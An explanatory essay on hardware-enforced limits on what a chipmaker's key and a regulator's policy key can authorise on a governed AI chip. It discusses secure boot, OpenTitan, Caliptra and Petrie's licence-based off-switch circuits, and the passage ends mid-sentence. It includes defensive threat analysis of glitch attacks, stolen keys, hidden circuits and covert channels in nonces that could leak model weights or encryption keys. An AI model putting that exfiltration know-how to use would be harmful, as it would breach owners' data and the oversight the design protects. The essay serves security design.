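# Hardware-fixed limits on what each signing key can do on a governed AI chip

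## Firmware, signing keys and the case for limiting each key

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. It has several small controllers that run firmware, the low-level code that starts the chip, sets clock speeds and voltages, brings up the memory and network links, and reports faults. The chipmaker normally writes this code, rather than the owner (the company that buys the chip and runs work on it), and the chip accepts new firmware only if the chipmaker has digitally signed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that other manufacturers supply components for the same accelerator, often with their own firmware. An owner may therefore already depend on more than one signer.

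Some proposals for AI governance would use signed messages to enforce rules on chips after sale. A governed AI chip is a data-centre AI processor with a built-in mechanism that enforces or verifies rules on its use. It would take instructions from two signers. The chipmaker holds the vendor key and uses it to approve firmware. An oversight body, such as a regulator or a treaty organisation, holds a policy key and uses it to set whether the chip may run, how much and for what purpose. A buyer who does not trust both signers will want to know whether the chip has hardware-fixed limits, which are bounds on what each key can do that are built into the circuit and that no signed message or update can change.

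### What a signature proves

A digital signature depends on two mathematically linked numbers. The signer keeps one of them, the private key, secret and hands out the other, the public key. To sign a firmware image *m*, the signer first computes its hash *H(m)*, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one bit of the image changes, and then uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature *s*. The chip holds the public key. It recomputes the hash from the image it has received and runs a test:

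Verify(public key, *H(m)*, *s*) = true or false

Nobody without the private key can, in practice, produce an *s* that passes.

Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018), in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, a bulletin of the US standards institute NIST, state that a passing signature check establishes that the code has not changed since it was signed and that a known party controlled it at that time. The check does not establish what the code does. A fix for a temperature sensor and a routine that copies the owner's data to a network port both pass if the same key signed them.

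The chip could also check code for known bad patterns, but no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some forbidden thing. People must therefore judge the code's content before it is signed. Cooper and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that only authorised code is signed, and they list theft of the private key and the signing of malicious code among the threats. In either case the signature is valid, so the chip accepts the code.

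### From power-on to the first signed firmware

Secure boot applies this test at start-up. In a typical design, the first instructions come from mask ROM, memory whose contents are fixed by the chip's physical layout at manufacture, so not even the chipmaker can rewrite them afterwards. This code reads the chipmaker's public key, or a hash of it, from the ROM itself or from fuses, which are one-time programmable bits. It then reads the first firmware image, runs the signature test, and hands over control only if the test passes. That firmware can test the next image in the same way, so trust in every later stage depends on the unchangeable code. According to the Nvidia product brief quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), a device called CEC on a version of the H100 authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU may boot from it.

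Old firmware poses a separate problem because a release with a known security hole still carries a valid signature. Rollback protection stores a minimum version number that can only rise, and the chip refuses anything older. This works only if someone raises the number. Petrie observes that an attacker could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on any chip last updated before the fix. An attacker can also disturb the supply voltage at the right moment to make the signature check pass when it should fail, if the chip lacks defences against this. Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common physical attack on secure boot.

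Even when secure boot works perfectly, it only controls which code may start. Once running, that code can affect anything the controller's wiring lets it reach, and on most chips this gives one signer's key control over nearly everything the chip does. Petrie's proposal, for example, would use a firmware update to make chips, including those already sold, stop computing unless they hold an unused licence from a regulator. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. The proposal is meant to protect public safety and may be sensible, but the update would arrive by the same route as an ordinary bug fix and would restrict machines that buyers had paid for as unrestricted.

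### Two signers with different jobs

Chipmakers need a way to update firmware on chips already in use, since complex code has faults and some of them are security holes. An oversight body, by contrast, needs a way to permit, reduce or stop computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives that role to a central authority, such as a national regulator or treaty body, which would set computation quotas and issue licences. Petrie argues that chipmakers should probably not make these decisions themselves, because refusing a customer a licence is bad publicity, which gives them a conflict of interest.

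Giving the regulator and the chipmaker separate keys does not by itself limit what either key can do. In Petrie's 2024 design, the regulator signs only small licence files, and its public key sits inside the firmware image that the chipmaker signs. An owner therefore cannot substitute a different key, but the chipmaker could sign a new image that contains another regulator's key or has no licence check. The regulator's key is limited to licences only because the chipmaker's firmware uses it only to check them, and the chipmaker can replace that firmware.

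### Why two signatures are not a limit

An obvious remedy is for the chip to accept an update only if both parties have signed it. Petrie and Aarne describe the general version, in which any *k* of *n* authorised parties must approve. The chip hashes the new firmware and checks the signatures one at a time against its stored public keys, skipping any signer who is not on its list or has already been counted. It accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures. With a chipmaker and one oversight body, *k* and *n* are both two.

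*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, separation of privilege, is to use locks that need two keys. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005) reproduces the reasoning, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to R. Needham. Different people or organisations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. If an AI chip required two signatures, a thief with only the vendor key could install nothing, and neither signer could impose new restrictions without the other.

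The procedure still only accepts or rejects the code, and code that passes can do everything it could have done with one signature. If the two signers agree to install a routine that reads the owner's data, the chip will run it. Such a routine could also be approved without collusion. One government may have legal authority over both the chipmaker and the regulator, so two signatures can amount to one decision, or the oversight body's reviewers may miss something in a large firmware image and approve it in good faith. A foreign buyer has reason to worry about all three possibilities. The table compares the arrangements.

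| Arrangement | Vendor key alone | Policy key alone | Both keys together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor key unlimited | Anything firmware can do | Whatever the vendor's firmware allows | Anything firmware can do |
| Both signatures on every update | Nothing | Nothing | Anything firmware can do |
| Hardware-fixed limit on each key | Repairs inside a fixed boundary | Restrictions on use | Those repairs and restrictions, nothing else |

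Joint signing also gives each party a veto, which can do harm when the update is an urgent repair. The harm is greater if firmware expires. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that devices that must install regular updates to keep working would all lock down if the approvers could not agree on the next one. Letting a few approvers extend the life of the current version would help, but then an approver could publicly endorse a stricter update, secretly sign an extension of the old version, and keep running it in its own data centres.

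Petrie and Aarne suggest varying the number of signatures required by type of update. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a parameter within a set range might need fewer signatures. This is closer to limiting what a signature can authorise. But in their scheme an approved update may also change the rules for approving later updates, so enough signers could remove the different thresholds.

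### Least privilege and three promises

Separation of privilege requires more than one party to agree to an action. Least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, holds that every program and user should have only the powers the job requires. In their airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, and a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list. The airline may want to keep that list from reservation agents so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Requiring two reservation agents to act together would not serve the same purpose, because two who agreed could still print the list.

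For a governed AI chip, least privilege leads to three promises about a signing key:

- The key may restrict use of the chip.
- The key may not read the owner's data, such as model weights, training data or users' queries.
- The key may not add hidden functions, meaning behaviour that nobody has disclosed to the owner.

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it and unauthorised denial of use. Protection systems ordinarily try to prevent all three. On a governed AI chip, the designer must let an outside party deny use without letting it read or alter anything, which is a less familiar problem. A solution is also hard to verify. A tester can show that a key restricts use by sending the restriction and watching the chip stop. No comparable test shows that a key can never read data, because proving a negative requirement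 means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed of security in general.

The promises are probably harder to keep for the chipmaker's key than for the oversight body's. An oversight body could in principle do much of its work with short messages that contain no code, and a circuit that accepts only such messages leaves little room to hide anything. The chipmaker has to supply new code. Every repair adds some behaviour, and a repair to the firmware that manages memory may need access to the same paths that carry the owner's data. Keeping hidden functions out of the reach of the chipmaker's key is therefore likely to be the hardest part.

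Allowing a key to restrict use also creates a risk that someone will use it to do so unfairly. A circuit can detect that no valid licence has arrived, but it cannot determine whether the oversight body had a good reason for withholding one.

### Where the proposals come from, and what exists in 2026

Much of this work began with export controls. When the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips in October 2023, it asked for technical mechanisms that might justify exemptions, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS. One candidate was offline licensing, which Aarne et al. and Kulp et al. had already outlined. Petrie worked out the firmware version in 2024, giving the regulator and the chipmaker separate keys, but the hardware did not separate what each key could do.

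In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a more ambitious system for international agreements in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They would enclose each accelerator in a tamper-proof casing with a small auditable processor that checks what goes in and out. A quorum of parties would sign the processor's firmware. To ensure that nobody could use the mechanism as a backdoor to spy on chips or interfere with them at will, they relied mainly on open-source design, outside audits and the owner's control over what leaves the device. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) named this component the guarantee processor and left open who would set its rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. This flexibility is deliberate, since nobody knows which rules AI will require in ten years, but it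 is in tension with fixed limits because a processor that can enforce any future rule needs broad powers now.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes scattering thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which stops one essential operation unless it has recently received a valid licence. The public key for checking licences is part of the circuit layout, so a firmware update cannot replace it. One stated security goal is that nobody should be able to exploit these circuits to extract data secretly, manipulate computations or block legitimate use. Of the published designs, this comes closest to a hardware-fixed limit on a policy key, but it leaves the vendor key's power over the rest of the chip unchanged.

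No AI chip on sale in late 2026 appears to divide signing powers in this way. However, CNAS found that chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary security features, and that some firms sell operating licences that let them remotely switch off particular functions. When the 2024 proposal for flexible guarantees was published, a prototype was being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but its builders did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 governance mechanisms in April and classified on-chip metering as still requiring research and development, meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. That category includes both the off-switch circuits and the guarantee processor.

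Nvidia announced a hardware "kill switch" in September. Lacsina (2026), in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, describes a product that quarantines AI agents that cross security boundaries, which is a different task from dividing authority between two signers. Manufacturers disclose little about remote shutdown features (Sharma, 2026, *'Kill switch'*), so an undisclosed division of powers could exist somewhere, but it would give a buyer no assurance.

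## How a circuit can limit what a signature authorises

A signature check establishes that a particular key approved a message. To limit that key, a chip must also check whether the key may authorise the requested action. If firmware does this second check, whoever signs the firmware can remove the check, so a chip designer may prefer to build it as a circuit.

### Checking a command in silicon

Suppose a governed AI chip contains a command receiver, a small block of logic that takes signed messages from outside the chip. Each message has a key number, a command code, an amount (such as hours of computation), a nonce and a signature. The nonce is a number used once, which the chip generates for each request so that nobody can reuse an old message. The receiver handles a message in six steps:

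1. It copies the message into a buffer and blocks further writes, so that nobody can swap the contents after the check.
2. It uses the key number to select one of the public keys stored on the chip. If it finds no such key, it discards the message.
3. It hashes every field except the signature and runs the signature test with the selected key. The hash covers the amount, so an owner cannot turn a signed grant of ten hours into a grant of a thousand.
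4. It compares the nonce with the one the chip issued.
5. It looks up the command code in a fixed list of what that key may do.
6. If every check passes, it activates the circuit that carries out the command. Otherwise it discards the message and changes nothing.

Existing security hardware does much of this, though mostly for firmware images and with code in ROM. *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes how the ROM code in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, performs the equivalent of steps 2 and 3 on the images that start the chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open-source security block that chipmakers can build into data-centre processors, including GPUs. Caliptra's command buffer accepts writes only from the component that has locked it, so no other component can alter a message halfway through.

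Caliptra also saves storage by keeping a single 48-byte hash that covers the vendor's whole list of keys, since one type of key it accepts is 2,592 bytes long. The firmware image therefore includes the full key, and the ROM code checks it against the stored hash before using it.

The permission list in step 5 needs very little hardware. For two keys and six commands it has twelve bits, and the designer can connect each one permanently to the voltage that stands for 1 or the voltage that stands for 0. The decision on command *c* from key *k* is then:

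run(*c*) = valid AND fresh AND allowed(*k*, *c*)

Here "valid" is the result of the signature test and "fresh" is the result of the nonce comparison. If the designer has wired allowed(*k*, *c*) to 0, the answer is 0 whatever the holder of key *k* signs. As with secure boot, an attacker with physical access could still disturb the voltage as the chip decides. CHIPS Alliance lists redundant decision-making, in which the chip repeats a critical check, as one defence.

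### When a limit is hardware-fixed

Each key has a set of commands it can authorise, drawn from those the circuit can carry out. A fresh message takes effect only if its signature verifies under a key and the command it contains is in that key's set.

The limit is hardware-fixed only if no permitted sequence of commands changes *P*. This includes sequences that combine commands from several signers, because signers could collude.

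Suppose the vendor key may only install firmware, but the chip keeps its permission list in memory that firmware can write to. The vendor signs a firmware image that adds "read memory" to the vendor's own entry. The chip accepts the image because the vendor may install firmware, and it then accepts the vendor's command to read memory. Every step followed the rules in force at the time, yet the vendor now has a power it lacked when the chip was sold. Wiring the list into the circuit prevents this because firmware can't change the wiring.

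A fixed list is still not enough, because a command can do more than its name suggests. "Install firmware" permits everything the installed code can do. If the controller is connected to the owner's memory, a vendor key whose only command is "install firmware" can be used to install code that reads that memory, without any change to *P*. The chipmaker must therefore also limit what the installed code can reach.

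Permissions may also depend on the chip's lifecycle state, such as manufacturing or production. Many security chips record this state because factories need to test and configure them in ways that would be dangerous after sale. OpenTitan's ROM refuses to boot if the chipmaker key named in the firmware is not permitted in the current state. Hardware signals tied to the lifecycle also turn software access to the chipmaker's root key on or off. A buyer of such a chip needs to know *P* in every state the chip can still enter. If a signer could move the chip back into a testing state with open debug ports, its restrictions in the production state would offer little protection.

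CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* describes hardware that clears the device's secrets and switches the key store to known dummy values when Caliptra enters debug mode. An engineer can then examine the block but cannot recover the secrets it held. A governed AI chip could likewise erase the owner's data from its main memory before opening any debug access. Repairs would be less convenient, since an engineer often wants to see the memory as it was when the fault occurred.

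### Refused commands and absent functions

A chip can deny a key a power in two ways. It can refuse a command, which means it has a circuit that could carry out the command but does not activate it for that key. In the notation above, a refused command is in *C* but not in *P(k)*. The chip can also lack the function, which means the command receiver has no circuit for the action, so the command is not in *C*.

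A mistake in the signature test, the permission list or the gates that combine them may let through a command that the chip should refuse. An attacker could also steal a key that has the permission, or a government could order the key's holder to use it. None of this can activate a function that the chip lacks. If the receiver has no connection to the owner's memory, someone who has stolen every signing key still cannot use the receiver to read that memory.

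It is also easier for an inspector to confirm that a connection is missing than that the chip will always refuse a command. Confirming a refusal requires showing that the chip refuses the command in every state and after every permitted sequence of other commands. For a missing connection, the inspector can trace the connections outwards from the receiver in the circuit design. If none of them leads to the owner's memory, directly or through other components, no message to the receiver can make it read that memory. Tracing connections reduces Saltzer and Schroeder's problem of negative requirements to a finite search, at least for threats that use the chip's ordinary logic. The inspector must still confirm that the factory built the chip to that design.

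Engineers already use this approach to protect cryptographic keys. Each Caliptra device has a unique secret from which the hardware derives the device's identity. The hardware recovers this secret at start-up, clears it immediately after use, and keeps the resulting keys in a vault that software cannot read. For Caliptra's most valuable secrets, CHIPS Alliance assumes that an attacker fully controls all replaceable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own privileged firmware, so the protection cannot depend on who signed that firmware. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* similarly describes keys that the hardware supplies to other circuits without giving software direct access to them.

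The word "direct" matters because software that cannot read a key may still be able to make the hardware use it. OCP L.O.C.K., a related CHIPS Alliance design for storage drives, ensures that no drive firmware ever has access to the key that encrypts the stored data. But the drive must decrypt that data whenever its owner reads a file, and hostile firmware might be able to copy the result. A promise that firmware cannot read the encryption key is therefore much weaker than a promise that it cannot obtain the data, so any claim that a function is absent should name the exact function.

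If an oversight body later needs a function that the designer left out of the chip, it will have to wait for new chips. The designer also cannot leave out functions that the owner needs. An AI accelerator must read its own memory constantly, for example, so it will always have circuits for reading memory. But the designer can leave out any connection between those circuits and the parts of the chip that act on commands signed with the policy key or the vendor key.

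### Where to keep the limit

The permission list, the public keys and the other settings have to be stored somewhere, and the choice determines who can change them later.

| Place | Who can change it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit layout or mask ROM | The chip's designer and factory | Before manufacture only |
| Fuses | Anyone whom the chip allows to burn them | Once per bit, in the factory or after sale |
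| Lock bits | Code that runs before the lock closes | After each reset |
| Updatable firmware | Whoever can sign new firmware | At any update |

A limit fixed in the chip's layout is the firmest. Petrie would put the public key for his off-switch circuits in the layout, because writing it to one-time programmable memory after manufacture would allow accidental or deliberate errors. But a mistake in the layout is also permanent. OpenTitan considers it risky to set security options in mask ROM and puts only the most critical ones there. It sets others in ROM_EXT, a replaceable extension of the ROM that the chipmaker signs.

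Fuses let a manufacturer give each chip different settings, but burning one may either narrow or widen what a signer can do. In Caliptra, burning a revocation bit permanently disables one of the vendor's keys, while burning a different bit permanently turns off rollback protection, so that old firmware can load again. A buyer would need to know which bits are still unburnt and what each one does.

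The buyer would also need to know who can burn the remaining bits. CHIPS Alliance requires chipmakers to control the burning of fuses after sale but lets them choose the method. If ordinary firmware controls the burning, whoever signs that firmware can decide which fuses to burn. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* describes a stricter arrangement in which a hardware controller, without software, manages the memory that records the lifecycle state.

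A lock bit is a setting that, once the chip turns it on, blocks changes or access to part of the chip until the next reset. In OpenTitan, each boot stage closes off parts of the chip that later stages do not need. The earliest stages do not run again until the next reset, so later code cannot call them to reopen what they closed. A reset reopens those parts, and their protection then depends on whichever code runs first. No signer can stop mask ROM from turning on the lock, but if signed firmware turns it on, that firmware's signer can issue a new version that leaves it off.

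Caliptra protects its running firmware by locking its instruction memory during normal operation. To install an update, a circuit resets the processor and unlocks the memory, and the ROM code then verifies the new firmware before running it. Because the memory unlocks only at a reset, the first code to run afterwards is the ROM code, which nobody can change.

Updatable firmware gives the weakest protection. In the NIST report *Hardware-Enabled Security*, Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022) note that firmware offers attackers more points of entry than hardware does and is relatively easy for them to modify. A limit in firmware can still restrain a party that does not control the firmware, such as the regulator in Petrie's 2024 proposal.

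A governed AI chip would most naturally have the permission list and the original public keys fixed in its circuit layout, with fuses used only to retire keys. Lock bits could protect settings that have to change at each start-up, provided that code in mask ROM sets those bits.

### Permissions for two keys and an owner

The next table applies these distinctions to a governed AI chip. "Absent" means no circuit lets the party perform the action. The entries describe a design goal, and some are much harder to achieve than others.

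| Action | Vendor key | Policy key | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting compute | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Withholding compute | Not allowed, but bad firmware could stop the chip | Allowed, by sending no licence | Allowed, by switching the chip off |
| Installing firmware | Allowed, within a fixed boundary | Absent | May decline an update but not write one |
| Reading memory | Absent | Absent | Allowed |
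| Sending data out | Absent, except for fault reports | Absent, except for nonces and status | Allowed |
| Replacing keys | Absent, but may retire its own key for a spare | Absent, but may retire its own key for a spare | Absent |

The policy key's column is the easier of the two to build, because the circuit that receives its licences can be separate from the rest of the chip. Unlike the other actions, withholding compute is not a command. The oversight body does it by sending nothing, so the chip has no message to reject and no entry in *P* could prevent it. The designer can only decide how the chip behaves when a licence does not arrive.

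The entries in the vendor's column are less secure. Firmware that controls clocks and voltages can stop the chip, through a fault or on purpose, and a permission list cannot distinguish a bad setting from a good one. The owner's right to decline updates helps, because an owner can test new firmware on a few machines first, but it also allows an owner to refuse a fix for a security hole. The entries for reading memory and sending data out are true only if the chip confines the vendor's firmware as well as the vendor's commands. Even the permitted fault reports could contain hidden data.

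Designers might want to let signers replace their keys, since thieves may steal a private key during the years a chip is in use. But a general command to replace keys would be dangerous, because whoever could send it could replace any existing key with a new one and take over its powers. Caliptra avoids the need for such a command. In the factory, the manufacturer burns in a hash that covers a list of vendor keys, with up to four of one common type. If a thief obtains the key in use, the vendor can have its revocation bit burned and start signing with the next key on the list, which the hash already covered and which has the same powers as the old one.

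Strictly speaking, revocation changes *P*, because the old key loses all its powers. A buyer who worries about keys gaining new powers could accept this exception, because revocation only removes them. However, the spares will eventually run out, and an attacker who can burn revocation bits could deliberately make that happen sooner.

### How OpenTitan divides authority

OpenTitan and Caliptra both divide authority between a chip's maker and its owner. Their designs show which limits engineers have fixed in silicon and which they have left to replaceable code, though neither design has a policy key.

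OpenTitan calls the maker the silicon creator and the buyer the silicon owner. The creator supplies the mask ROM and signs ROM_EXT, while the owner signs what runs afterwards, from the bootloader to the operating system. The mask ROM accepts ROM_EXT only with a valid signature from the creator, so the owner cannot replace ROM_EXT with its own code. One company can also fill both roles, which leaves the buyer with no authority of its own on the chip. OpenTitan compares that case to the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip whose buyers cannot alter its software.

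When the roles are separate, OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* gives the owner three kinds of key: one to sign code, one to unlock the device for a new owner, and one to endorse the new owner's keys. The device accepts or rejects an ownership command according to which key signed it. This is a working example of *P(k)*, since an employee who holds only the code-signing key cannot release the device to a buyer. The unlock request must include a random number that the device generated when the current owner took over, so nobody can reuse a request from an earlier sale.

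The creator can endorse a new owner for an unlocked device, but it cannot unlock a device that already has an owner. So if a customer returns a chip without unlocking it, the creator cannot assign it to anyone else. A foreign buyer of AI chips might value this kind of protection, because it would prevent the manufacturer from transferring control of a machine to another party.

However, the creator signs ROM_EXT, the code that enforces this rule, and could sign a version without the check. ROM_EXT can also access the whole memory map unless it locks itself out of parts of it. OpenTitan gives the owner some protection against a dishonest update. The owner can always inspect the creator's code and controls software updates after the transfer. The chip also uses a hash of the creator's code to calculate its identity, so a changed version should be detectable. These measures make abuse harder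 to hide, but they do not put a hardware-fixed limit on the creator's key. The owner, by contrast, is subject to a check in mask ROM that no later signature can remove.

### How Caliptra divides authority

CHIPS Alliance published the first version of Caliptra in March 2024 and a major revision in July 2025. Caliptra requires both the vendor and the owner to sign the same firmware image. At start-up, the ROM code compares the vendor's and owner's keys with the hashes in the fuses and checks that the vendor key in use has not been revoked. It then verifies both signatures, checks the hashes of the firmware's components and, unless rollback protection is off, rejects any version older than the minimum.

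Unchangeable code therefore prevents either party from installing firmware alone. But as with any two-signature arrangement, the two signatures together still authorise anything that firmware on that controller can do.

The owner's protection also depends on a fuse setting that the chipmaker may not provide. If the fuses contain no hash of the owner's key, the ROM accepts whatever owner key the firmware image contains. A vendor could then sign an image twice, once with its own key and once with an "owner" key that it had just created. Caliptra includes the owner key in its attestation, a signed statement about the firmware and settings that the chip is running. A careful owner would notice the wrong key there, but only after the chip had started the firmware, so it is safer to burn the hash into the fuses on delivery.

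Caliptra provides a small example of separating the vendor's and owner's powers within a single image. The header has a field for each of them, and each field can hold start and end dates for certificates that the chip issues. The vendor's signature does not cover the owner's field, and the owner's dates take precedence, so the owner can choose these dates without the vendor's agreement. Doing so does not give the owner control over the rest of the image.

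Caliptra's hardware does less with commands than a governed AI chip would need. It can identify which component of the larger chip sent a command, and it prevents two components from using the command buffer at once, but it does not control how the firmware interprets the command. The signed firmware header specifies which component has higher privileges. The equivalent of *P* is therefore in replaceable firmware, and the two signers together could change it.

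Caliptra also has a narrow scope, covering tasks such as checking firmware, recording what the chip has loaded and signing statements about it. CHIPS Alliance does not require it to handle the main flow of data through the processor. In an AI accelerator, Caliptra could check the firmware for other controllers before they run it, but it would not by itself prevent that firmware from reading the owner's model weights.

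Starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra could still save a chipmaker work, because both projects have public designs for checking signatures and protecting keys. The chipmaker would also need to add a receiver for the policy key and wire that key's permissions into the layout. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) name the two as promising examples of open-source projects whose components might go directly into an internationally trusted chip. They expect such components to avoid many weaknesses of commercial designs, whose makers work to short deadlines and plan for less determined attackers. They also warn that reviewers may miss a subtle backdoor even in an open design.

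## A policy key that can only grant or withhold computing time

The off-switch that Petrie proposed in September 2025 is the clearest published example of a policy key with a single power. Its circuits accept only one kind of signed message, a licence, and all a valid licence does is let the chip do more work. The design exists only on paper. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this kind, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

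### How the off-switch works

Petrie calls each of the thousands of small circuits in this design a security block. One block might control an adder, and another a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. Each block also stores a usage allowance, the number of operations it may still perform. A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is 0 and the block's operation is off.
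2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce. The chip sends it out, probably through the owner, to the holder of the policy key.
3. If the key's holder approves, it signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that is part of its circuit layout, and checks that the licence matches the nonce.
5. If both checks pass, the block adds the amount in the licence to its allowance.
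6. The block subtracts one for each operation. When the allowance reaches 0, the operation stops until another licence arrives.

Petrie designed the chip to stop when it receives no new licence, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. This design also suits data centres that are deliberately kept offline, where, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out, people can carry the requests and licences by hand.

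Petrie uses thousands of blocks to resist tampering. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic they control. However, Ansari observes that the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie would therefore mix several block designs, so that one flaw could not unlock the whole chip. An inspector would then have to examine several designs instead of one to confirm that the policy key has only one power.

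### Checking the figures

The largest part of each block is the circuit that checks signatures made with ECDSA, a widely used signature method. Petrie estimates that a compact version needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator can take as few as 70 transistors, so under 40,000 is a reasonable estimate for the whole block. At 40,000 each, ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's physical design, so the engineering work could be greater than the transistor count suggests.

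The nonces must not repeat, or an owner could use an old licence again. Petrie assumes a million chips that take two licences per block per day for five years, and puts the total number of earlier licences at 36 × 10¹². The chance that a new nonce matches one of them is:

36 × 10¹² / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵

The total is correct for 10,000 blocks per chip, although the paper's calculation uses only 1,000, which would give a tenth as many licences. The difference does not matter in practice, because an owner who could request a million nonces a second would wait about 300 billion years, on average, for a match, and the old licence would then top up only one block. This assumes that the generator is truly random. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in case an attacker biases one of them.

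Under the same assumptions, with 10,000 blocks per chip, the oversight body would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 every second. A practical version might need one signature to cover many nonces.

### Why a licence cannot read data

The policy key can authorise only one command, "add to the allowance". The block has no circuit that could interpret a licence as a request for data. Someone who stole the policy key could issue unlimited licences and make the off-switch useless, but could not use the key to read the owner's model weights.

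This limit holds even if the cryptography is weak. Petrie sketches an alternative block that uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, which the authoriser also knows, and each licence must include the 50 bits specified in a random request. After five years of monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half the secret bits and could guess the rest of a licence in about a year, but the forged licence would still only raise an allowance.

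It is harder to show that the block itself cannot leak the owner's data. That data passes through the adder or switch that the block controls, and Petrie would place the security transistors right beside that logic so that any tampering risks breaking it. Because the security circuits are so close to the data, an inspector has to check what each wire carries. One wire may carry a signal from the allowance counter to enable the logic, and another may carry back a report that an operation has taken place, but none may carry the data to the circuit that produces nonces.

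A dishonest designer or factory could add such a wire and even arrange for a licence to activate it. The signer picks a fresh random number for every ECDSA signature, so it can produce many valid signatures for the same licence and use the choice between them as a secret signal. Petrie's defence against hidden circuits is to audit the final design, then take apart and photograph a sample of the finished chips.

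Even with an honest block, the oversight body can tell from a chip's licence requests roughly how much computing its owner does and when, because the chip needs a new licence each time it uses up the old one. This reveals far less than access to the data would, but a company might still prefer to keep it from a foreign regulator.

The oversight body might also be able to corrupt the owner's results by licensing only some blocks. Petrie notes that if any local part of the chip is broken, the overall computation will be faulty. Depending on what the unlicensed blocks control, the chip might stall, or keep running and give wrong answers. To guard against this, the owner's computer can use the public key to check that every block has a valid licence for the same amount before loading the set. The designer could also add a circuit that stops the whole chip cleanly as soon as any block's allowance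 runs out.

### How much data the nonces could hide

The off-switch has one permitted output, its random nonces, that someone could misuse to carry hidden data (a covert channel). Petrie estimates that sending the nonces requires about 10 kB of output and acknowledges that this may raise concerns about data theft, especially at data centres with no outside connection. Encrypted data looks just like random numbers, so an owner who inspects a nonce cannot tell whether it came from a random number generator or contains 16 encrypted bytes of a model.

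The policy key cannot create this channel by itself. Someone would also have to build a hidden circuit into the blocks or misuse the controller that collects the nonces. Petrie suggests using an existing microcontroller on the chip as the collector, and it would normally run the chipmaker's firmware. If that firmware replaced a real nonce with stolen data, the block would reject the returned licence because it would not match the block's nonce. The firmware would have to make extra requests to keep the chip running, and an owner who counted requests might notice. A hidden circuit inside the block would be harder to catch because it could store the false nonce and accept the licence as usual. In either case, the data would go straight to the oversight body, so the two signers could leak data together even though the policy key cannot do so alone.

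The amount of data that could escape is easy to calculate. Suppose that each chip sends *b* bytes of nonces per round, that there are two rounds a day, as in Petrie's estimate of licence numbers, and that *n* chips each send a different part of a file of *S* bytes. The time needed is:

days = *S* / (2 × *b* × *n*)

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. At 10 kB per round, one chip would need 50 million days to send it. But 10 kB is enough for only about 600 nonces of 16 bytes each. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kB per round, so it could send the model in one-sixteenth of the time.

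| Hidden data | At 10 kB per round | At 160 kB per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB from one chip | About 137,000 years | About 8,600 years |
| 1 TB from 100,000 chips | 500 days | About 31 days |
| A 32-byte key from one chip | One round | One round |

The channel is too slow to steal a large model using a single chip, but it might be fast enough using a large data centre. A developer may well have replaced a model within 500 days, but probably not within a month. These figures are worst cases because they assume that every bit of every nonce carries stolen data and that the chips can divide the file among themselves without error.

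Small secrets are a much more serious problem. A 32-byte encryption key fits into two nonces, and someone who had already copied an encrypted model, perhaps from a backup, would need only that key from the chip. Limiting the number of nonces therefore protects the weights of a large model but not an encryption key, because even the smallest useful licence round has room for a key.

### Nonces that an owner can check

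Petrie also proposes a block without a random number generator, because it is difficult to verify that such generators work properly. The block's nonce is its unique identification number followed by a count of the licences it has used. The nonces never repeat because the count only rises. The block stores the count in antifuses, a type of fuse that a high voltage switches on, and writes one for each licence.

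These nonces are useful to an owner because they are predictable. If block 4,017 has used 212 licences, the owner knows which nonce must come next. A computer between the chip and the outside world can block any outgoing nonce that differs from the expected value, which leaves no spare bits for hidden data. The chip doesn't even need to send its nonces, because the owner can work them out from its own records and send them to the oversight body. An isolated data centre would then only have to let licences in.

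These blocks have drawbacks of their own:

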